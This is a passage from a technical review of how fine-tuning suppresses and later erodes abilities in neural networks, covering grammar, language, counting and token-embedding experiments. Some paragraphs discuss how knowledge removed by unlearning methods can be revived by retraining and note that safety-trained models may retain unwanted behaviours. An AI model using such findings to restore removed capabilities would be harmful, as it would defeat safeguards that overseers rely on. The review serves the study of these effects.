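Luo and colleagues also had the fine-tuned networks complete sequences whose first half came from the full grammar, including the deleted rules. Once suppression was complete, the networks nearly always used only kept rules in the second half, and it usually fitted the first. So they could still process deleted rules in the first half, even though they rarely produced them. Much later, many of the completions no longer fitted. This happened almost only when the first half contained deleted rules, which suggests that the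 networks had lost the ability to process them.

It is less certain that the features were overwritten. Luo and colleagues fitted linear probes for the hidden symbols, using only sequences written with kept rules. These probes eventually failed on deleted rules too. This shows that the network no longer represents z z the way it represents x y, but a probe refitted on deleted rules might still succeed.

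Relearning speed gives some further evidence. Luo and colleagues took one network at several points in its fine-tuning, retrained it on the full grammar, and counted the steps until the deleted-rule share returned to 45%. When fine-tuning had suppressed the deleted rules but the network still had their representations, it relearned the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. From the latest point, it relearned the top level faster than a new network and the other three more slowly. The bottom level returned slowly from every point. A new network learns it in very few steps, whereas a fine-tuned one first has to undo the suppression.

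### What sets the speed of suppression

The time a network takes to stop using deleted rules at level ℓ grows roughly as m_keep^(ℓ/2). With m_keep = 3, this factor is about 1.7 at level 1 and 9 at level 4, so the network takes about 5.2 times as long to stop using deleted rules at the top level as at the bottom.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the first gradient. They treat the pretrained features as fixed and let only the output layer learn. The first change in the network's predictions is then proportional to the difference between next-token probabilities in the fine-tuning data and in the pretraining data.

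At level 1 this difference is easy to compute. With m = 6, about six tokens can follow the first token of a pair, each with probability 1/6. Fine-tuning leaves three of them, each with probability 1/3. Three probabilities rise by 1/6 and three fall by 1/6, so the squared changes add up to 6 × 1/36 = 1/6. In general the sum is 1/m_keep − 1/m.

At level ℓ, a chain of ℓ rule choices separates the context from the next token, so there are about m^ℓ possible paths before the deletion and m_keep^ℓ after it. Different paths lead to different tokens, and as their number grows the probabilities even out, both before and after. The squared changes then add up to about

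1/m_keep^ℓ − 1/m^ℓ.

If m_keep is much smaller than m, the second term hardly matters, and the typical change is proportional to 1/m_keep^(ℓ/2). Weakening the gradient by some factor increases the number of steps needed by the same factor, which gives the observed rule.

The agreement is less exact than it looks, because m_keep is half of m in the main experiments and the second term is therefore not negligible. With that term included, level 4 should take 3.8 times as long as level 1, not 5.2 times. Yet the curves for the different levels lined up when Luo and colleagues rescaled them by the simpler formula, which omits the term.

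Luo and colleagues consider the argument justified only for level 1. At higher levels, the right prediction depends on combinations of hidden symbols, which an output layer on fixed features may not be able to express. The lower levels have also altered the loss by the time the higher ones begin to change. To test the argument, they replaced the network with a linear approximation around its pretrained weights, so that its features could not adapt. Suppression then began at the usual time for level 1 but later than usual for the others. The higher levels therefore need some adaptation inside the network, even though synonyms keep nearly the same representation. Luo and colleagues leave the full explanation open.

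Learning time in pretraining depends much more on the level than suppression time in fine-tuning does. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, showed that correlations between tokens reveal the hidden symbols, and that deeper symbols require longer-range correlations, which take more data to detect. In the networks of Luo and colleagues, the time to learn level ℓ grew roughly as m^(ℓ+1) from level 2 upward. At m = 6, learning level 4 takes about 36 times as long as learning level 2, while suppressing level 4 takes only about three times as long as suppressing level 2. A likely reason is that fine-tuning can reuse the hidden symbols that had to be learned in pretraining.

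### Why the representations are lost so much later

The deleted rules no longer occur in the fine-tuning data, so no example directly trains the network to process them correctly or incorrectly. Luo and colleagues propose that the network's representations of these rules decay because random differences between batches keep moving the shared weights.

Changing the learning rate tests this idea. Adam rescales its updates, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at every step. If all the steps go in the same direction, the weight moves a distance of ηt after t steps. If their directions are random, most of them cancel, and the typical distance is η√t. Moving a weight by 0.01 at η = 0.0001 therefore takes 100 steps in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Tripling η cuts these numbers to about 33 and 1,100, so a change should take a third as many steps if it comes from a steady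 gradient and a ninth as many if it comes from accumulated noise.

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned with learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. The curves for the deleted-rule share coincided when plotted against ηt, while those for q^R and the linear probes coincided when plotted against η²t. Late in training, the distance of the weights from their pretrained values also grew as √t, as in a random walk. A lower learning rate therefore delays both stages and widens the gap between them. At a tenth of the rate, suppression takes ten times as long and the loss of the representations takes a hundred times as long.

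Continued suppression of tokens that don't occur did not cause q^R to fall. The usual training loss never stops lowering the probability of these tokens, which might slowly damage the representations. To test this, Luo and colleagues changed the loss to ignore any wrong token whose logit was more than 8 below the highest one (about 3,000 times less probable). The deleted-rule share then levelled off at a small value, which confirms that the suppression had stopped, but q^R fell along the same curve as before. Together with the effect of the learning rate, this makes batch noise the best explanation in the grammar.

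Pashakhanloo (2025) analysed similar drift in small networks that keep training after their performance has settled (*Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*). Inputs irrelevant to the task still disturb the weights, and the representations of relevant inputs slowly rotate while performance stays the same. Under plain gradient descent on random samples, the drift rate grows with the square or the cube of the learning rate, depending on whether the noise persists at the solution. Tripling the learning rate therefore makes drift 9 or 27 times faster, so the ninefold effect in the grammar does not hold for every optimizer.

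Only the deleted rules suffered, presumably because the kept ones still occur in the data and their gradients correct the damage.

### Weight decay and a pull toward the old weights

If movement of the weights destroys the representations, anything that speeds it up or holds it back should change when they are lost. Luo and colleagues tried one intervention of each kind:

- Weight decay pulls every weight toward zero: θ ← θ − ηλθ.
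- The opposite intervention pulls it toward its pretrained value θ₀: θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ).

Both take about 1/(ηλ) steps to have their full effect, where λ sets the strength of the pull.

With strong weight decay, the probes failed after about 1/(ηλ) steps, well before noise alone would have made them fail. Weight decay made little difference when it acted more slowly than the noise. The pull toward the pretrained weights delayed the failure, and a strong enough pull prevented it for the entire run.

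Neither intervention changed how quickly the network suppressed the deleted rules, and their share of the output stayed low even under the strongest pull. Suppressing them takes only a small change in the weights, which the gradient maintains against the pull. Such a pull can therefore preserve a feature inside the network even when the feature rarely appears in the output.

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, reached the same conclusion about weight decay from a simpler model. Their model gives each feature its own adjustable vector, so only weight decay changes the vector of an absent feature, by shrinking it. Whether this does harm depends on overlap with other features. They measure how cleanly the layer represents feature i by

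C_i = (φ_i·φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i·φ_j)²,

where φ_i is the vector of feature i and the sum runs over all features, including i. Suppose that two features have vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Then C is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 for each. If one vector shrinks to half its length while the other stays the same, its C falls to 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.0625) = 0.5. The weaker feature is now harder to tell apart from its neighbour. A feature at right angles to all the others keeps C = 1 as it shrinks, although later layers read a weaker signal.

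In ordinary language models, pulling the weights toward their old values has only partly prevented forgetting. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, taught two models facts about invented authors and tested them on four general benchmarks. For Qwen3-4B, a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights reduced the average drop in benchmark scores from 9.6 to 5.4 points without lowering accuracy on the new facts. For Llama-3-8B, it reduced the drop from 9.0 to 6.4 points. The models may have kept more than these scores suggest, because benchmarks measure only the output, and in the grammar experiment the pull had no effect on the output.

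### English, French and Turkish

To see whether real text behaves like the grammar, Luo and colleagues pretrained a small language model, with about 34 million weights, on 3.3 billion tokens of mixed English and French. They made this text by machine-translating web documents between the two languages, then rebuilding each document with the language of every sentence chosen at random. The content of a sentence could therefore appear in two ways, like a symbol in the grammar. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the model on English alone.

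They measured how often the model wrote French and how well it predicted an English sentence after a French context. To test the representations, they compared the activations at the end of a French sentence with those at the end of the same words in shuffled order. If the two become alike, the model no longer distinguishes meaningful French from shuffled words.

The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but its activations for real and shuffled French became alike only after about that step. Until then, French context helped the model predict English as much as English context did. It helped less afterward, and by the end of fine-tuning it helped little more than it helped a model that had never seen French.

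The relearning results were consistent with these measurements. When Luo and colleagues resumed bilingual training at step 100, French recovered almost at once. When they resumed at step 1,000 or later, relearning French took almost as long as learning it did in a model pretrained only on English. The results were similar when they removed English instead of French, and when they paired English with Turkish, whose grammar has much less in common with English.

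The gap between the two stages was much narrower than in the grammar, and noise may not have ended the second stage. The first 100 steps cover about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the pretraining text. Weight decay can't have been the cause, because it needs about 170,000 steps to take full effect at these settings, and the pattern was similar without it. Random drift also seems too slow, given how long it took in the grammar at a somewhat higher learning rate. A small model still has plenty to learn from English text, unlike from the restricted grammar, so steady gradients may have reused weights that French needed. Repeating the learning-rate test on these models could have distinguished noise from steady gradients, but Luo and colleagues did not do this, and they fine-tuned only once per language.

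### Formatting in Python code

Luo and colleagues investigated the same question in full-sized code models, using Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. Besides the experiment on indentation, they ran one on ways to insert a value into a string. In Python, a programmer can write `"Hello %s" % name`, `"Hello {}".format(name)` or `f"Hello {name}"`. They converted the first two styles to the third, fine-tuned the models on the result, and used the same kinds of measurement as for French.

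The two stages separated only in limited cases. In the others, the activations may have changed together with the output, or they may hardly have changed during the run. If they hardly changed, the feature stayed suppressed to the end, which is what we would expect, based on the grammar, from a short run at a low learning rate.

### Large steps and features that the new task does not need

The learning rate also affects features that still occur in the data but no longer help with the task. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) studied this in a diagonal linear network, one of the simplest models in which features can be learned. Each input feature i has two weights, uᵢ and vᵢ, and contributes uᵢvᵢxᵢ to the output. The features used by the pretrained network only partly overlapped with those the new task required. There were fewer training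 examples than features, so many solutions fitted the data perfectly.

Rofin and colleagues trained this network with either small or large steps until the training error was almost zero. With small steps, it stayed closer to the pretrained solution and kept more of the features that the new task didn't need, while with large steps it lost many of them.

Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose that uᵢ = vᵢ = 1 and that batch noise pushes both weights down and then up again. If each push changes a weight by 10% of its current value, both go from 1 to 0.9 and then to 0.99. Their product is then 0.98, so the feature has lost 2% of its strength. With pushes of 1%, it loses only 0.02%. Training with smaller steps takes more of them, but even with ten times as many, the loss is about 0.2%.

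Small steps do not guarantee that an unneeded feature survives. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) analyses the limit of infinitely small steps in networks whose two layers start out nearly balanced. Training is then biased toward solutions that reuse the pretrained features with the same sign, and the network needs fewer examples to learn a related task. But training is not biased toward keeping the features' old strengths, and it may set some of them to zero.

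Rofin and colleagues found the same effect of the learning rate when they fine-tuned four language models, each with about a billion weights, on conversations with an assistant. They compared runs at the same training loss, so that a higher learning rate didn't simply mean more learning. At any given loss, models trained with higher rates scored lower on six general benchmarks, and their activations had rotated further from those of the pretrained model.

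Rofin and colleagues found that most of the difference arose early in fine-tuning, before slow noise drift could matter much. Noise drift would also produce this pattern, because if ηt is fixed, so that a steady gradient has moved the weights equally far, the random movement η√t is proportional to √η. Rofin and colleagues attribute the difference to large steps partly overshooting. Doubling the step size roughly doubled the rotation of the activations but less than doubled the reduction in loss, so a model that takes larger steps rotates its activations more to reach the same loss.

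Forgetting also depends on the pretrained model. Training steps overshoot more easily when the loss curves steeply around the current weights, which researchers call high sharpness. In several language models, Rofin and colleagues found that sharpness rose as developers lowered the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, and that later checkpoints forgot more when fine-tuned. In one model, forgetting jumped just as the learning rate began to fall. But when they lowered the rate in a short pretraining run of their own, sharpness did not rise, so the cause remains uncertain.

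A lower learning rate reduces new learning more on some tasks than on others. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to use software tools. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1.03 points less on the new task but preserved 9.27 points more of its old abilities. The reduction was larger when Prashant and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors. With a small fixed learning rate, the model lost 1.5 points on general benchmarks instead of 9.6, but its accuracy on the new facts was 65.8% instead of 83.5%. Neither group tested whether the lost abilities were still represented inside the model.

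### Frequencies between zero and the old value

Luo and colleagues varied how many rules they deleted. This changed the frequency of the remaining rules, but a deleted rule always had frequency zero. Their results therefore show how long a network keeps a feature that is absent from the fine-tuning data, but not how often a feature must appear for the network to keep it indefinitely.

The effect of frequency on learning is known for this kind of grammar. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, gave the rules at one level unequal frequencies and trained networks to classify sequences by their top symbol. In their theory, which matched the measured error curves, the number of examples needed to learn a rule is inversely proportional to its frequency. They did not fine-tune the networks afterwards,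 so the result doesn't cover forgetting.

The noise account suggests how far a weight should drift when a rule is rare. Suppose that noise moves the weight by about η at each step, while occasional examples of the rule pull it back by an average fraction κ of its displacement. The weight then settles at a typical distance of η/√(2κ) from its old value. If κ is proportional to the rule's frequency, as it would be under plain gradient descent, the weight drifts ten times as far for a rule that is a hundred times rarer. Above some frequency, the network would then keep the rule however long training lasts, and that threshold would be lower at lower learning rates. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with the deleted rules included at several low frequencies.

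## Capabilities that fine-tuning hides and later training revives

In 2023, Jain and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning removes old abilities or only hides them. They found that the old ability usually remained, hidden by a small change they called a wrapper. Work from 2025 and 2026 supports this explanation of forgetting early in fine-tuning, but also describes a slower loss that a wrapper doesn't explain.

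### Two kinds of network that count letters

Jain and colleagues needed networks whose abilities they knew, so they built some with Tracr, a tool that converts a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. One program counted how often the letter "a" occurs in a string, so the network built from it could do this without any training. They then fine-tuned that network to count "b".

They trained other transformers, with about 3 million weights, on strings from a formal grammar. Each example consists of tokens that name a task, such as counting the letter a in the last 40 positions, then 250 letters, then the answer. Pretraining covered five kinds of task and lasted up to 200,000 steps. In the main experiments, they then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on counting b alone, so the old task of counting a never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

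These experiments varied two other frequencies:

- In pretraining, 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the counting examples asked for b, and most of the others asked for a.
- In fine-tuning, a misleading cue accompanied the answer in 0%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the examples. The cue was that b occurred exactly once more than a, so a network could get the right answer by counting a and adding one.

The table gives accuracy in percent after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001, measured on strings without the cue. Before fine-tuning, all of these networks counted occurrences of "a" almost perfectly.

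| Share of b in pretraining | Cue in fine-tuning | Counting a | Counting b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Never | 10.2 | 99.8 |
| 0.1% | Always | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| 10% | Never | 85.3 | 99.9 |
| 10% | Always | 13.5 | 3.6 |
| 30% | Never | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| 30% | Always | 41.2 | 19.6 |

The fine-tuning data in every row left out counting a, so the frequency of that task can't explain the differences. Without the cue, networks kept the ability to count a if they could already count b. Those that had practised b in 10% or 30% of the counting examples before fine-tuning started at 99.9% accuracy on b and had little left to learn, while those that had practised it in 0.1% started at 27.1%.

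Shorter pretraining supports this explanation. After only 50,000 steps, a network with b at 10% counted b correctly just 15.8% of the time. Fine-tuning without the cue then reduced its accuracy on a to 10.9%, compared with 85.3% after the full pretraining. The frequency was the same in both cases, but the network had not yet learned to count b. (The shorter pretraining may also have made counting a less robust, although accuracy on a was 99.9% at that point.)

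When every fine-tuning example had the cue, the networks came to depend on it. They answered almost perfectly on strings with the cue and poorly on strings without it, even if they had counted b correctly before. When 80% of the examples had the cue, networks with b at 10% or 30% still counted b correctly.

These patterns are somewhat irregular. At ten times the learning rate and without the cue, accuracy on a was 92.6% when b was at 10% but 14.7% when b was at 30%.

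### Finding the old ability inside the network

To see whether the fine-tuned networks still computed the number of a's, Jain and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the output of each block of layers. In most conditions, the probes were about as accurate on these networks as on the pretrained one. Of the two lower learning rates tested, only the higher led to a clear drop in accuracy, and only when b had been rare in pretraining.

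The probes could read the number of a's better when the cue appeared more often in fine-tuning. But with b at 10% or 30%, the cue made the networks' own answers for that number much worse. Both results make sense if the networks were counting the a's and adding one, because they would still need the old count but would no longer give it as the answer.

The researchers also tried to restore the old answers by pruning, which means deleting parts of a network. Deleting a weight w changes it by −w, so the loss on counting a's changes by approximately −w × g, where g is the gradient of that loss with respect to w. For example, deleting a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 should lower the loss by about 0.1. So they ranked weights by w × g and deleted those with the highest values. In the trained transformers, they applied this to neurons, by which they meant whole rows of a weight matrix.

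After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 of several thousand neurons restored the ability to count a in networks that had rarely been trained to count b, but lowered accuracy on the new task. In the compiled network, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on a by more than 60 points, but only if the fine-tuning data had contained the cue.

Fine-tuning can suppress an ability by adding a wrapper, a function applied to the ability's output. Suppose the pretrained network computes f(x), the number of a's in string x, and the fine-tuned network computes g(f(x)), where the wrapper is g(n) = n + 1. Removing g leaves f, so the wrapper only suppressed the original ability.

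When a network already has the ability that a new task requires, fine-tuning can strengthen that ability without adding a wrapper. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found this in a language model fine-tuned to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Existing components became stronger and new ones copied what they did, but no new mechanism appeared, even with longer training.

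### The revival test

Jain and colleagues then used reverse fine-tuning to see how quickly the old ability would return:

1. They pretrained a network to count a.
2. They fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps to count b.
3. They trained it on counting a again, at a low learning rate.
4. They counted the steps until it was accurate on strings without the cue, and compared this with a control network pretrained to count b and then trained to count a.

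The control needed about 4,500 steps, and reached perfect accuracy only at the higher of two learning rates. Networks with b at 10% or 30% in pretraining needed between 100 and 1,000 steps, so they relearned 4.5 to 45 times as fast. Networks with b at 0.1% needed about 3,000 steps, so they relearned only 1.5 times as fast. The evidence that the ability remained is therefore weakest in the networks that fine-tuning damaged most, where the probes were also least accurate.

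In another experiment, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned networks to answer the old task incorrectly, giving the number of b's when the prompt asked for the number of a's. These networks relearned to count a's about as fast as the others, and faster than the control.

### Children's stories without twists

The same researchers repeated the test on language models with 91 million weights, pretrained on short children's stories. Each story came with an instruction that listed features such as dialogue or a plot twist. The researchers fine-tuned the models on data without twists, then retrained them on stories that all had one. The table shows how often (in percent) the models wrote a twist when the prompt asked for one, for two of the three fine-tuning methods.

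| Fine-tuning data | Learning rate | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories with twists removed | Higher | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Stories with twists removed | Lower | 69 | 88 | 75 | 94 |
| Also prompts for a twist, followed by stories without one | Higher | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Also prompts for a twist, followed by stories without one | Lower | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
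| Control: no twists in pretraining | | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

Removing every twist from the fine-tuning data did not stop the models from writing twists on request. The share of stories with twists fell to the control's level only when fine-tuning also included examples that contradicted the old behaviour, in which the prompt requested a twist and the story had none.

The figures for relearning are rough. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. If so, the difference between 44% and 31% after 30 steps is two stories. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached. Probes could also detect a twist nearly as well after fine-tuning as before.

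### What fast relearning proves

A model may relearn a capability quickly because it has related features, just as knowing English helped a network learn French. A comparison model that can count b controls for this only if its related features are as useful as the fine-tuned model's. The retraining examples also teach the task that the researcher then tests.

Testing a model on facts that are absent from the retraining data avoids both problems. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them, such as when a person was born. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

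The researchers copied the model at various points during fine-tuning, retrained each copy on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. Accuracy on the untrained half was nearly 100% for copies made during the first 150 steps, and still 96% for a copy made at the end of fine-tuning. The model had kept almost all of the facts but no longer gave them as answers.

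Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had used the same reasoning to test methods meant to remove knowledge from a model. Retraining on some of the removed facts restored 88% of the pre-removal accuracy on other removed facts that could not be guessed from the first set. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrains on paragraphs about the same subject that leave out the direct answers. This test is somewhat weaker because related text can still help a model guess.

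The number of training steps needed for recovery is harder to interpret than the recovery of untrained facts. It depends on how far the weights have to move and how large the gradients are, neither of which measures stored information. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs a case where a model recovers in one step even though its training excluded the entire relevant dataset. It also shows that recovery speed can vary while the information in the model stays the same.

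Slow learning can be an equally misleading sign that a model has no stored knowledge of a subject. *DETER* (2026) compared models that had never seen a subject with models whose pretraining actively suppressed it. The suppressed models later learned the subject more slowly, even though the models that had never seen it had no stored knowledge of it. In the bilingual model of Luo and colleagues, the advantage in relearning French shrank as fine-tuning on English continued, so the result of a single test may also depend on when it takes place.

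### Old facts that return without retraining

A network sometimes recovers forgotten facts during fine-tuning itself. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small transformer on facts about two groups of invented people. They split the possible answers, such as home towns, in half and gave each group answers from a different half. They then fine-tuned the network on new people, whose answers all came from the second group's half. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed before the network had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then declined slowly for the rest of the run.

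As with the absent image classes, each training example shifts the activations of other inputs in proportion to their similarity to it. All questions about home towns have the same form, so any two of them have a similarity of at least about α. If δ is the average gradient with respect to the activations of the new facts, a step at learning rate η shifts the activations of every old fact by roughly −ηαδ.

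When all the new answers lie in the same half, their gradients point in similar directions and δ is large. The model's predictions for the old facts then shift together toward that half, making answers from the other half less likely. When the new answers came from both halves, the gradients largely cancelled, and recall of the old facts declined slowly without collapsing.

The recovery depends on normalization, which rescales the network's activations to a fixed length. Suppose the part of an activation that identifies a particular fact has length 1, and the shared shift has length 3 at right angles to it. The total length is √10, so dividing by it shrinks the identifying part to 0.32. This does little harm until the network has learned the new facts. Distinguishing them then depends on their identifying parts, so training reverses the shift for both new and old facts.

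Palit and colleagues tested this by subtracting the average change in the logits of the old facts. This removed the collapse, much as adding a constant had revived the absent classes of an image classifier. Only the slow decline, which came from changes specific to each fact, remained.

The researchers found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The model partly recovered the old facts after fine-tuning on invented people with randomly assigned answers, but not after fine-tuning on real products and their manufacturers, possibly because the kind of product hints at the kind of manufacturer, so the shared shift remains useful. In both cases, the researchers could restore most of the lost facts by removing a single direction from the change to each weight matrix, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This suggests that even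 the apparently permanent loss was mostly suppression, at least in this model.

### Evidence for and against the wrapper account

According to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a dominant view is now that fine-tuning mainly draws on abilities from pretraining. Some of the most direct support comes from *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), which measured how the weights move when an ability returns. The researchers erased a logical clause that a network had learned, then fine-tuned the network on unrelated clauses. The erased clause came back, and the weights moved back almost exactly along the line of the original erasure.

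*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that language models recovered forgotten facts after training on examples that had the same format but were about other entities. Training on text about the same entities in a different format did not have this effect. The forgetting had apparently changed how the models responded to a form of question more than it had changed what they knew.

*HyperRepair* (2026) attached small extra networks to fine-tuned language models without changing the models' weights. The combined models reached 93.4% of the base models' average score on general tasks. This is weaker evidence that fine-tuning only hid the abilities, since the extra networks may have supplied some of what was missing.

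It is less clear that the change made by fine-tuning is always a wrapper, meaning a small change confined to one place. Jain and colleagues often found wrappers in the later half of the network. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports an experiment on thirteen pairs of models, in which the later layers of each fine-tuned model were given activations from the model it was made from. The fine-tuned models then behaved much like the originals. Their later layers could still process the old activations, as the wrapper account predicts, but a wrapper entirely within those layers should have preserved the fine-tuned behaviour. More generally, a model may still be capable of an unwanted behaviour that it no longer shows after safety training.

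Whether the wrapper account holds also depends on the learning rate. In the compiled network, Jain and colleagues could revive the ability to count occurrences of "a" after fine-tuning at a rate of 0.01, but not at 0.1, which had disrupted the original computation. Their fine-tuning lasted only 10,000 steps, whereas the grammar experiments ran for up to ten million and eventually damaged the representations themselves. The wrapper account also doesn't describe features that remain in the network but become active on new inputs, as some do after chat training.

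## Tokens that the new text rarely or never contains

Fine-tuning a language model on a new kind of text can make most of its vocabulary rare at once. If a model trained mainly on English continues training on Korean, the English tokens almost disappear from its data. Han and colleagues found that many input embeddings receive no gradient in this situation, and they traced much of the resulting forgetting to the output layer. This layer stores one vector per token, called its output embedding, just as an image classifier stores one vector per class. These vectors keep moving when their tokens are absent, and Adam makes them move a long way.

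### Why an absent token's score only goes down

At each position in a text, the network computes a hidden state h, the activations that enter the output layer. The logit of token v is z_v = w_v·h, where w_v is the token's output embedding. If y is the target, the token that actually comes next, the loss is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ exp(z_j).

The derivative of the last term with respect to z_v is exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_j), which is p_v, the predicted probability of v. The term −z_y contributes −1 if v is the target and 0 if it isn't. Since z_v = w_v·h, the gradient is

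∂L/∂w_v = (p_v − 1) h if v is the target, and p_v h otherwise.

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so each step moves the target's vector toward h and all the others away from it. If a token is never the target, its vector moves away from h at every step.

Suppose the vocabulary consists of the Korean words *na* ("I") and *neo* ("you") and the English word *the*. To keep the arithmetic simple, h is always 1, each output embedding is a single number that starts at 0, and the learning rate is 1. The target alternates between the two Korean tokens.

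| Step | Target | Logit of *na* | Logit of *neo* | Logit of *the* | Probability of *the* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | *na* | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.21 |
| 2 | *neo* | 0.09 | 0.45 | −0.55 | 0.18 |
| 3 | *na* | 0.75 | −0.03 | −0.72 | 0.14 |
| 4 | *neo* | 0.16 | 0.70 | −0.86 | 0.12 |

The Korean logits go up and down, while the logit of *the* falls at every step. Each push on that logit equals p, the current probability of *the*, so it shrinks from 0.33 to 0.14. Once p is small, and if the other logits stay the same, each step adds about η, the learning rate, to 1/p. At a learning rate of 0.01, p takes 100,000 steps to fall from 1/1,000 to 1/2,000, and another 200,000 to halve again. Plain gradient descent therefore lowers the probability of an absent token more and more slowly.

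### How Adam turns small pushes into large moves

Adam changes a weight by η × m / (s + ε) at each step. Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradient, s is the typical size of its recent gradients, and ε is a constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m is much smaller than s and the weight hardly moves. If the gradient stays at the same value g, m and s are both about the size of g, so the step is close to η even when g is small, as long as the size of g is well above ε.

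In the example, each step would then lower the logit of *the* by about η. At η = 0.01, the token's probability would halve every 69 steps, whether it was one in a thousand or one in a million, so the fall would no longer slow down as it does with plain gradient descent. Developers use lower learning rates with Adam, so the step counts for the two methods aren't directly comparable.

In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) found that in language models, Adam's running average of the squared gradient of a token's embedding is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. Adam therefore multiplies a token's updates by a factor about 10 times larger if the token is 100 times rarer. Their variant, Coupled Adam, uses one average of squared gradients for the whole vocabulary.

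Kar trained a small language model on artificial text in which half of the vocabulary never occurred. The average log-probability of the absent tokens ended at −27.4 with Adam at a common setting and −13.5 with gradient descent with momentum, so the absent tokens were about a million times less likely under Adam. With Coupled Adam, the average was −13.2. Adam also lowered the logits of the whole vocabulary, but only the fall relative to other tokens matters, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the predictions.

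In the models that Han and colleagues trained on Korean, the weights with the smallest gradients moved about as far in 120 steps as those with gradients over a hundred times larger. They also moved in a much steadier direction, with a net distance of 67% to 90% of their total path, compared with 25% to 43% for the weights with the largest gradients. These figures cover whole models, so they don't isolate the output layer.

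The theory also predicts that absent tokens move away from the average hidden state. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model, the predicted direction and the main direction of movement had a cosine similarity of 0.40. That is above the roughly 0.03 expected by chance but below the 0.7 or more that the researchers had hoped for, so the average hidden state explains only part of the direction.

Comparisons between optimizers are less conclusive. *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021) found that plain gradient descent often forgot less than Adam on small test problems, but this conclusion could change with the measure of forgetting. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) compared GPT-2 models that used either Muon or AdamW (Adam with a separate weight-decay step) for both pretraining and fine-tuning. Muon balanced learning and forgetting better than AdamW on general instructions,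 and about equally well on mathematics and code. Muon usually trains only the hidden layers, while AdamW trains the output layer, so such comparisons may not test this mechanism at all.

### Freezing one part at a time

To find where forgetting starts, Han and colleagues trained six models with up to 1.4 billion weights on 40 million tokens of Korean. They measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English and code, and learning as the fall in loss on Korean. They then repeated the training many times, each time freezing one group of weights at its pretrained values. They grouped the weights by location and by the size of s at the end of an ordinary run.

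The table shows the percentage of forgetting that each freeze prevented. The freezes in the first three columns cover equal numbers of weights, and the last column gives the loss of Korean learning in brackets.

| Model | Output embeddings, smallest s | Input embeddings | Other layers | Other layers, larger s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 31.4 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 56.3 (40.7) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.7 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 43.8 (23.8) |
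| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37.0 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 57.0 (13.5) |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31.3 | −1.0 | 4.4 | 25.5 (1.0) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51.0 | – | 12.3 | 26.8 (36.3) |

Qwen uses one table of vectors for both input and output, so its input embeddings can't be frozen separately. The sixth model, Pythia-160M, collapsed at the learning rate used for this comparison. At a lower rate, freezing its output embeddings in the same way prevented 68.8% of forgetting.

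Freezing the output embeddings with small gradients did not reduce learning in any of the five models. The last column shows that changes in the other layers also cause much of the forgetting and, in most models, are needed to learn Korean, so it doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusion that forgetting and learning happen in separate parts of the network. The percentages can't be added together, because freezing one part also changes how the rest of the network trains.

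A more direct test of the mechanism is to update an output embedding only on steps when its token occurs in the batch, which removes the pushes on all other steps. This prevented 38% to 70% of forgetting in the same five models.

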